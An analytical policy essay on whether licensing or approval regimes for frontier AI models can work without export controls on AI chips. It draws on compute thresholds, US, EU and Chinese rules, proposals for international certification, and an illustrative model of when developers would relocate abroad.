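# Approving AI models and controlling chips: does one work without the other?

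## What approval regimes are, and why AI training depends on scarce chips

An approval regime for artificial intelligence requires a government to test, review or license a model before its developer trains or releases it. Most proposals aim at frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train models near the limit of current capability, because those models are the most likely to help someone build a biological weapon, to break into critical networks or to escape their developers' control. A government's power to inspect training runs largely ends at its border, but its power over compute (the computing power that trains and runs models, and the chips and data centres that supply it) can reach further, because chips are physical goods and few companies make them. Debates about approving models therefore often turn to who may buy chips.

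### From chips to users

A frontier model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through the model, and software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the model's predictions a little closer to the data. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips working together. Engineers then train the model further on narrower examples, reward it for good answers and teach it to use tools. Once the model is deployed, users send requests and it computes replies. One reply takes very little compute compared with a training run, but replies to hundreds of millions of users can add up to far more compute than the training took, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

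Before releasing a new model, the developer usually uses it in-house to write code and do research, and outsiders see little of this stage. The developer can then offer the model as a hosted service, keeping the parameters on its own servers and retaining the ability to withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall those copies.

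A government can step in when a developer buys or rents chips, starts a large training run, begins using the finished model internally, or releases it. Earlier checks catch more, because a check at release comes too late if the model is stolen or misbehaves while it is still in-house. But a regulator who acts before training has to judge a model that does not yet exist. Controls on chip sales avoid this problem, since the regulator needs to know only who is buying and how many chips.

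### Which models a regime covers

Most laws identify frontier models by the amount of compute used to train them. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The article on thresholds compares a training run's total FLOP to the distance a car has covered; a chip's FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26.

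Nvidia's H100, a training chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, though developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 25,000 would take just under four months, and would pass the European threshold in less than two weeks.

Published estimates and laws count training compute differently. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The AI Act counts everything the developer does to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning. The same model can therefore be below a threshold under one counting method and above it under another.

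Legislators like compute as a regulatory trigger because a developer can estimate it before training, a regulator can check it afterwards, and so few organisations can afford to exceed the threshold that universities and small companies stay out of scope. Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but practical skills can improve abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose sharply only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counters that this scoring is often appropriate, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. A regulator can use a threshold to choose which models to examine, but exceeding it does not show that a model is dangerous. The paper recommends using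 thresholds this way and updating them, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

The thresholds also become outdated quickly in the other direction. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, it would rise from the European threshold to the Californian one in about a year and a half.

### How strong approval can be

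The United States relies for now on voluntary testing. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework that lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify based on a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently not qualify. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

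Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, though the leading developers had not seen its details before the White House called them in for a briefing. The NSA's deputy director did not disclose which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The text was still secret in mid-October, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, with some justification. At the government's request, OpenAI confined GPT-5.6 to a limited preview on 26 June and released it broadly only on 9 July, after more testing. Hogue-Spears (2026) recounts the episode in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming* and also quotes a White House official insisting that no permission was required. In September, six AI companies signed another voluntary accord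 with the White House, on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Two proposals in Congress would require outside scrutiny of AI developers without making them seek permission. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, licensed private auditors would assess how well frontier developers control catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would license the auditors and write the rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks this is far stronger than the existing state laws, under which a company can comply with a cursory safety document, but identifies a gap in enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire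 an auditor or for withholding records, but it is unclear whether it could act against one that cooperated with the auditor, received a damning report and carried on. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describes stronger enforcement, in which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block deployment once an auditor found a product too dangerous. Even on that reading, the developer would not need anyone's consent beforehand, and a judge would decide whether to stop it.

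On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and four other cosponsors. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency reports and promptly report serious incidents. Bigger developers would also need annual independent audits, and the largest, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.

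The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90. The risk must be of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, and the government carries the burden of proof. "Approval" is still a poor description of the bill, because a developer can go ahead unless the Secretary intervenes.

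Neither text is law. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had cleared eleven AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that this Congress does not pass before the next one convenes in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

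One way to gauge a regime's strength is by what happens if the tester runs out of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Under a true licence, the developer would have to wait for approval even if the evaluation ran late.

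Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has asked Congress for something closer to a licence. In June it proposed mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. In November its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) reads the essay as letting the government block internal training runs as well as releases, without having to show that danger was imminent.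 Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, which seems right.

Amodei would block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, and now prefers this to a cap on compute. Inspectors could check a compute cap at the data centre, but an agency that judges capability needs access to the model itself, which is hard to get if the model is abroad. Amodei evidently does not expect domestic rules to be enough, since an essay from earlier in the autumn paired them with coordination with China and with "holding the line on export controls".

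Amodei's proposed speed limit would forbid developers to use a new frontier model to build its successors until a waiting period had passed. He recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed itself to 14, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), attributes the difference to pressure to keep pace with rivals. Anthropic's reluctance to wait alone is some evidence that a country would be reluctant too. The proposal is still only an essay and doesn't bind anyone outside Anthropic.

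The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers but does not require them to get a licence before launch. A developer who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

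Under Article 17 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people. By April 2025, 346 services had filed. Hogue-Spears stresses that the measures govern the service and not the model. Research and internal tools are exempt, and the assessment deals with content much more than with dangerous capabilities, although Hogue-Spears expects Beijing could add tests for hacking or autonomy to the same filing without new legal theory. China has the firmest approval requirement for releases of any large AI power, but these measures place no check on training.

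### Who makes the chips

Training above either threshold takes specialised chips in bulk, and the route from design to working data centre runs through a handful of companies.

| Stage | What happens | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the processor and write the software that programs it | Nvidia (US), ahead of AMD and the in-house chips of Google and Amazon |
| Lithography machines | Light prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines behind the most advanced chips |
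| Fabrication | A foundry turns wafers into finished processors | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory chips beside the processor feed it data fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Data centre | Operators wire thousands of chips together and supply power and cooling | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US), with many smaller operators worldwide |

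A chokepoint is a stage of supply held by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others. Lithography is the clearest case because it depends on one company in one country, and fabrication comes close. Data centres are a much weaker chokepoint because anyone with money, electricity and chips can build them, and operators in dozens of countries do. The firms in the upper rows also answer to different governments, in Washington, The Hague, Taipei and Seoul, so no single state controls the whole supply chain.

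### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists reasons for checking on AI developers through their hardware. According to the report, frontier training requires compute, and compute has features that make it practical to regulate.

Large amounts of computing hardware are detectable because they use so much electricity. The 25,000 H100s in the example above would draw around 35 megawatts with their servers and cooling, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes, and the newest frontier sites are many times larger. A substation that supplies this power is harder to hide than a dataset on a disk.

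Compute can also be measured. A threshold in FLOP is workable only because officials can count chips and multiply by their speed and running time. No comparable unit exists for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm.

The Board puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%, so a rule that binds only a few manufacturers can affect nearly every buyer. That would change if a rival supply chain emerged.

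Finally, compute is excludable: if one developer has a chip, another does not, whereas algorithms and data copy freely. The main legal tool of exclusion is the export control, a rule requiring government permission to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls, with three basic terms:

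- An *export* is a transfer of a controlled item out of the country, or of controlled technology to a foreign national inside it.
- A *re-export* is a transfer of an item under US control from one foreign country to another.
- A *licence* is the government's permission for a transfer that the rules would otherwise forbid.

Chip controls depend most on excludability, which is less complete than it looks. Only one party can possess a chip at a time, but that party can let a customer on another continent use it over a network. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction and so defeat checks that depend on a chip's location or shipping records.

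## The case that approval fails unless chips are controlled

A developer could avoid needing a licence at home by renting chips in another country, building a data centre in a country with weaker rules on training or release, or moving the whole company there. All three count as relocation. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares relocation to the way early merchants avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, in a different jurisdiction.

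Some supporters of chip controls conclude that approval cannot work without them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues briefly that licensing works inside a country, while export controls work at the border and can stop an unregulated developer from collecting the chips. The paper proposes a worldwide system of control lists, permits and quotas for each buyer that would still let trusted buyers get a limited number of chips.

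### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cost: approval is costly to the developer, because the government may refuse a model or delay it.
2. Mobility: a developer can train a model anywhere that has enough chips.
3. Reach: a model trained abroad still reaches customers in the regulating country, or still harms people there.
4. Conclusion: approval alone shifts training to other countries and does not stop it.

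Chip controls are meant to make the mobility premise false. If permissive jurisdictions cannot get chips, a developer cannot avoid approval by moving to one. This depends on the claim that governments can deny a developer chips more easily than customers, staff or money. Critics of relying on compute controls mainly dispute that claim.

The cost premise looks weak for the rules now in force. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1–2% to the cost of a training run. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times larger. Few companies would relocate to another country to save 2%. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules can even speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and that investment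 flows towards regulated markets.

Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental policy, as Abiri acknowledges, and one review in that field found generally small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is only partly useful, because a factory that has to fit a filter can keep producing, whereas a developer that fails to get a licence has nothing to sell. Even if compliance is cheap, approval can cost developers a lot if the regulator can actually refuse a model or delay it for months. The most direct test is whether developers have left countries with strict rules.

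Most disputes about chips concern how easily training can move between countries. The disputes are over how tight the export rules are, how many restricted chips get through, and whether shortages have slowed anyone down. Forecasts of how much compute frontier AI will need also matter to this question. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on a few ordinary chips, training could happen anywhere, but chip controls could no longer prevent it. The argument that approval depends on chip controls is strongest if training can move easily between countries that have chips and is impossible in countries that don't.

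Governments may encourage relocation too. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns of a race to the bottom in which states weaken their rules to give their own firms an advantage. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri considers this strategic behaviour by countries and companies to be overlooked in the debate.

The reach premise covers both customers and harm, which call for different responses. People who think approval can hold without chip controls mostly have customers in mind, because a developer that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's rules wherever it trained the model. But a regulator can shut a product out of its market and still fail to protect the public, because people can cause harm without needing permission to sell anything. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from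 where they designed it, that AI-written scams can target people in any country, and that thieves can copy a model.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't show how much training would move. An approval regime that loses two of ten developers still covers the other eight, and whether it has failed depends on what those two build.

### When a developer would leave

A small illustrative model with invented numbers helps to show which of these quantities matter most. It also fills a gap in formal work on the subject. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study of developers, users and regulators, notes that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules but leaves this out of its equations. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a follow-up in which language models play the game, also leaves it out.

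Suppose that a developer with a planned model compares the value of staying, S, with the value of leaving, L:

S = (1 − p)V − dv

L = qkV − M

- V is the value of the project.
- p is the chance that the regulator refuses it.
- d is the number of months that approval takes, and v the cost of each month.
- q is the share of the needed chips that the developer can obtain abroad, including by renting them.
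- k is the share of the market that it can still reach from abroad.
- M is the cost of moving.

Let V be 100, with a 10% chance of refusal, a delay of six months at a cost of 2 a month, and a moving cost of 5. Staying is then worth 90 − 12 = 78. The value of leaving depends on chips and customers:

| Situation | q | k | L | Better choice (S = 78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips abroad, market almost fully open | 1 | 0.95 | 90 | Leave |
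| Few chips abroad, market almost fully open | 0.3 | 0.95 | 23.5 | Stay |
| Plenty of chips abroad, much of the market closed | 1 | 0.6 | 55 | Stay |
| Mild restrictions on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 76 | Stay |

With these numbers, the developer leaves whenever q times k exceeds 0.83. A government can prevent this by restricting chips, closing its market, or doing some of both. Cutting either q or k to 0.9 while the other stays at 1 would leave L at 85, and the developer would still leave. Cutting both to 0.9 would bring the product down to 0.81, so two measures that are too weak separately can be enough together.

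In the model, the argument also depends heavily on how strict approval is. The US government's voluntary testing delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days, which at 2 a month is a loss of less than 1. If there is no chance of refusal, staying is then worth about 99, while leaving is worth at most 95, even with every chip and customer available abroad. A regime this light therefore needs no chip controls to keep developers at home. Leaving becomes the better choice only once the expected loss from refusal and delay exceeds the loss from moving, and the stricter regimes that Amodei and others now want are much more likely to reach that point.

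Closing the market has no effect on a state-backed project that needs no foreign customers. For such a project k is 1 whatever import rules other countries adopt, so only q changes L, which is 95 with full access to chips and 25 with three-tenths of them. If the project is already abroad, it does not face the choice in the model, because it has no moving cost and was never going to apply. It will carry on with whatever chips it has. Chip controls can shrink or delay it, but they do not bring it under anyone's approval.

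Private developers also have more reason to leave after a refusal. Before applying, the developer in the third row prefers to stay, because staying is worth 78 and leaving is worth 55. If the regulator refuses its model before training, staying is worth nothing unless the developer can revise its plans and reapply, while leaving is still worth 55. The developer in the second row would also leave after a refusal, because leaving is worth 23.5. To keep a refused developer at home when 95% of the market remains open to it, chip controls would have to reduce q to about 0.05. Leaks in chip controls that hardly affect ordinary applicants could therefore have a large effect on refused developers, whose models approval exists to stop.

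The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that a developer with 30% of the chips gets 30% of the value. A shortage can also act as a delay. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did from 2010 to 2024, a developer with 30% of the needed chips is only nine or ten months behind. At the same loss of 2 a month, that delay takes away about 20, so leaving is worth about 70 instead of 23.5. The developer in the second row still stays, but by a narrow margin.

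### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would try to lower both q and k. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries and leaves each country to license its own companies. States would first agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of AI products with any part of their supply chain in an uncertified country, and ban exports of chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. In the strongest version, a country would have to write both bans into its own law to be certified.

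Tying the certificate to enforcement makes punishing violators the default. Under most treaties, the country that punishes a violator bears the burden while every member benefits, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to act. Here the trade bans would already be in force, and governments that wanted to spare a violator would have to act together to change the rules. A country outside the agreement could adopt the standards or try to build an AI industry without imported chips or access to the members' markets.

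The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and national regulators enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies.

Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties were much more likely to achieve their aims when they had a trade component. They also note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, though better aircraft must explain much of that. Their figures on money laundering are more relevant. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards for combating money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak measures. The share of countries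 complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that outside pressure can get governments to change their laws, but Trager and colleagues accept that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

Inside each certified country, regulators would license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. A data centre could not sell computing time to an unlicensed company or project, so a developer that had moved abroad could not rent chips in a certified country and train there remotely. The suggested threshold for models, 10^24 FLOP, was expected to be adjusted over time. Such thresholds quickly become outdated, and a cluster of 25,000 H100s would pass this one in little over a day.

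The design is also meant to make joining easy. A small state without its own AI regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, and would only have to supply the legal penalties. Large states would inspect their own developers, so they would not have to show foreign inspectors how their best models work. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major players and relying on the threat of exclusion to bring in others.

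The paper acknowledges several difficulties. Making both bans compulsory would take more political will at the outset than recommending them. If an important state later left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to its weaker form or collapse. The departure of a few large markets might be enough to cause this. Software is also harder to control than physical products, so the import ban would probably be evaded more than the chip ban, at least where a foreign model is available online. And the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation or limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

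A larger gap is that Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI. They exclude AI that governments build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. A certified government could therefore import chips legally and use them for a military model that no civilian regulator reviews. Only chip controls can hold back state-backed projects, but under this design those controls would apply only to countries that had failed to qualify.

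### Chips as the condition of membership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on chips much more heavily. Its plan starts with a domestic regime, in which a developer would notify its government before a frontier training run, submit a risk assessment and, in time, perhaps have to wait for pre-approval. Auditors would check how large data centres were using their chips, and regulators could eventually decide whether to allow the finished model's release. A company that refused oversight would lose the right to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run, and the plan also uses the denial of chips as the penalty abroad.

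The second part is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and promotes nuclear energy. The AI agency would set common standards for the national regimes, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It might eventually inspect data centres itself, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues describe would mainly assess governments. Belfield regards the two approaches as points on a spectrum.

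The third part, the Secure Chips Agreement, would pressure states to join. Its members would not export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. A country that later met the standards could start buying chips again. Governments would therefore gain access to chips by joining, and would have to keep their developers under oversight to remain members.

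Belfield expects that losing access to chips would hurt. Chips improve so quickly that a stockpile soon becomes outdated, so a country cut off from new generations would fall behind even if it had stocked up. The supply chain is also more concentrated than its nuclear equivalent. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The restriction would affect few ordinary buyers, since the chips in question make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

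The agreement would also give chip-producing countries a reason to maintain the ban. Suppose a state became what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and invited developers to train there without oversight. The countries that supply its chips would have strict rules of their own by then. They would be selling chips to a rival that undercut their industries, and the models trained there might endanger their citizens. Belfield concludes that they would stop selling. This conclusion follows if the supplying governments already have strict rules and care more about protecting them than about export revenue, but the United States does not yet have binding federal approval.

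At first, only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part in controlling chips. This may help explain a finding that would otherwise seem to weaken the case for chip controls. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and treats regulatory arbitrage as one reason for states to cooperate. It finds strong benefits from international cooperation on model evaluations and on oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. If five governments can decide who gets the chips, a worldwide agreement on distributing them adds less. Controls on renting chips would need more countries to take part, because many more have data centres.

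Belfield acknowledges that denying countries chips encourages smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and investment in rival supply chains. Belfield answers that existing export controls already create these incentives, and judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that home-grown alternatives were years if not decades away. An estimate cited in Feith's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee supports the judgement about alternatives for now. It puts the advanced AI computing capacity that China's Huawei will produce this year at only 1–2% of what the United States will produce.

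Two other drawbacks are political. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent an agreement that divides countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not, much as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object to its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. China might see the agreement as one more hostile measure. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on very large training runs. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if scaling failed, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

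Belfield adds a more drastic option, a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Manufacturers might eventually sell their best chips only to this project. No private developer outside it could then train frontier models, whether it stayed in the country or moved abroad. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could still withdraw. He rates the project as the least feasible of the alternatives.

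Both designs have the same difficulty with China. Access to chips works as an incentive only if a country that complies gets them. Belfield says that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer a way to loosen the present restrictions in return for verified assurances, but thinks an international agency without China is more likely. If China cannot join, the offer gives it no incentive to comply. Trager and colleagues note that certification would probably be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, because existing export restrictions also depend on other considerations. If a country expects to be refused chips on those grounds, controls might still slow its developers down, but they would give it no reason to adopt an approval regime.

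*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay accompanying Anthropic's June 2026 testing proposal, describes a looser club. A coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit less closely aligned countries that met its standards. Amodei also wants members to coordinate their rules on dangerous models, which he says would make the rules more effective and less burdensome. This is a weaker claim than saying approval fails without chip controls. The essay defends denying chips to adversaries mainly as a way to keep democracies ahead in military and economic power. Someone could accept that reasoning and still believe that no developer would ever relocate, so Amodei's support for both policies is weak evidence that either depends on the other.

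## The case that approval can hold without chip controls

Approval could work without chip controls if developers gained nothing by moving abroad or couldn't move. Supporters of market-access rules argue that developers would gain nothing, because a law can cover every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it. The argument that developers couldn't move is mostly about the United States, whose government may already have enough legal power to keep its frontier developers in the country. In June 2026 it used part of that power, without using chip controls, to force two of the most capable models in the world offline.

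### Access to a large market

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A frontier developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, for example, a developer must respect European copyright rules even if it trained the model in a country with looser ones, so that nobody gains an advantage by training there.

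Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European rules spread to companies and countries outside Europe. In Bradford's account, this requires five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to set strict ones. It also has to regulate something that cannot easily move away. Rules on what consumers may buy therefore spread more readily than rules on capital, because a bank can move its funds to another country, but Europe's 450 million consumers will not emigrate to buy a product. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

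Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the AI Act was still a draft. They thought parts of the Act would probably spread as companies adopted European standards everywhere and other governments copied the law. They expected the strongest effect on large American technology companies whose products the Act classes as high-risk.

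Frontier models meet the fifth condition only in part. Training is so expensive that no developer would train a second model just for Europe, so a rule about training data or methods is likely to affect the model the developer offers everywhere. Release is much easier to divide by country. A company that hosts its own model can offer it in one country but not another, or add a filter only for European users. Companies have already withheld AI products from Europe. An approval regime that acts at release therefore regulates the step that is easiest to divide by country.

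In the illustrative model from the previous section, suppose that Europe makes up a fifth of a developer's market and requires approval for sales there, with the same 10% chance of refusal and six-month delay. Applying would cost the developer about 4.4 out of a project value of 100, because both risks now affect only its European sales. Skipping Europe would cost 20, so the developer would apply wherever it was based. But if Europe refused approval, the developer would still have the other 80 and no reason to stop the project.

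Making market access depend on approval gives developers a strong reason to submit to testing, but it does little to stop a model that fails. It works best against hazards that reach people through the product, such as bad medical advice. It would be more effective if several large markets acted together, which is the purpose of the import bans that Trager and colleagues propose.

### Whether American developers could leave

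Most frontier developers are based in the United States, which gives it more leverage over them than Europe has. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes a company so unhappy with American politics or regulation that it wants to escape the government's control. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, above all its model parameters. Opening an office abroad would not be enough, nor would renting computing power from an American cloud provider's foreign sites, because the government could still give the provider orders.

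The president could block the chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Carrying controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps them. The executive branch can add items to the controlled list without asking Congress, and it has already used the same regulations to cut off the Chinese company Huawei.

To restrict the money, Redwood Research relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. After a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, IEEPA lets the government freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents have interpreted that phrase broadly, and Redwood Research expects that frontier AI slipping out of American control would qualify. The act would also apply to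 a company that left all its chips behind, because it would still need foreign landlords, banks and suppliers. People who break either law can go to prison.

The essay also argues that nobody could make such a move in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions from data centres whose locations the government knows. American banks, shipping companies and cloud providers would face penalties for helping.

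A company's remaining option is to abandon everything and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, although Redwood found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is. Replacing the chips would be hard because their manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, which the US government could threaten to withhold. Any international bank that wants to do business in America would have to refuse to serve the company. If the company's leaders took the model parameters with them, the sudden appearance of a very capable model with no visible training run would expose them.

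The argument is weakest on staff. None of these laws stops an engineer from resigning and moving abroad, and the essay accepts that individuals could leave with their private money, but argues that what they know is probably not enough to compete with the companies that stayed. That may be true for the first year. A group of senior researchers with a wealthy foreign backer and plenty of chips would be a more serious competitor, and whether they could get the chips would depend on chip controls.

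Although the present administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad, Redwood Research expects it to use its power to stop an AI developer from leaving the country. Chip sales make money for American companies and can be stopped later, whereas a departing developer takes its profits with it and is hard to bring back. Redwood expects the same reaction to a move to an allied country, and points out that the United States used the threat of sanctions to make European companies comply with its measures against Iran. Blocking a departure would also be legally easier than nationalising the company, since a president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress.

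This argument is persuasive about an entire company leaving suddenly, but a gradual move abroad is harder to judge. The essay predicts a backlash against that too, yet the government has encouraged some building abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions American-backed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. A Biden-era rule would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Each large site abroad slightly weakens the threat to withhold American chips, at least until the site's chips need replacing.

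IEEPA is also weaker against models, because the Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to control "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the act a shaky basis for restricting access to a model for this reason, and a company could try the same defence for a file of parameters. Bank accounts and chips are plainly not informational materials. The government has a stronger case for controlling parameters under export law, because they are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

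### Standing controls and reserve powers

Redwood Research's argument relies heavily on the government's power to stop chips from leaving the country. It shows that, for developers already in the United States, the government might be able to wait to use that power until one tries to leave, but not that approval can work without control over chips. Much of the disagreement with people like Belfield, who would make chip supplies conditional from the start, is about when to use chip controls.

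A standing control applies to every covered shipment, whether or not anyone is trying to escape a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to process licences and look for smugglers all year, and chip companies lose sales. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced one such control on 15 November, a rule meant to stop buyers from getting around the limits on shipments by using advanced chips remotely in third countries. A reserve power costs almost nothing until the government uses it. In the earlier model, a reserve power makes M, the cost of moving, so high that even a developer whose model has been refused would stay.

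But a reserve power works only on people who have something to lose in the United States. A developer that started in a permissive jurisdiction, with chips it bought legally years ago, has no American assets to freeze. The threat to a departing American company is also weaker if chips are easy to get elsewhere, so reserve powers work better when others maintain standing chip controls. Reserve powers could plausibly support an American approval regime for American companies, but they would do little about the state-backed foreign projects that chip controls mainly target.

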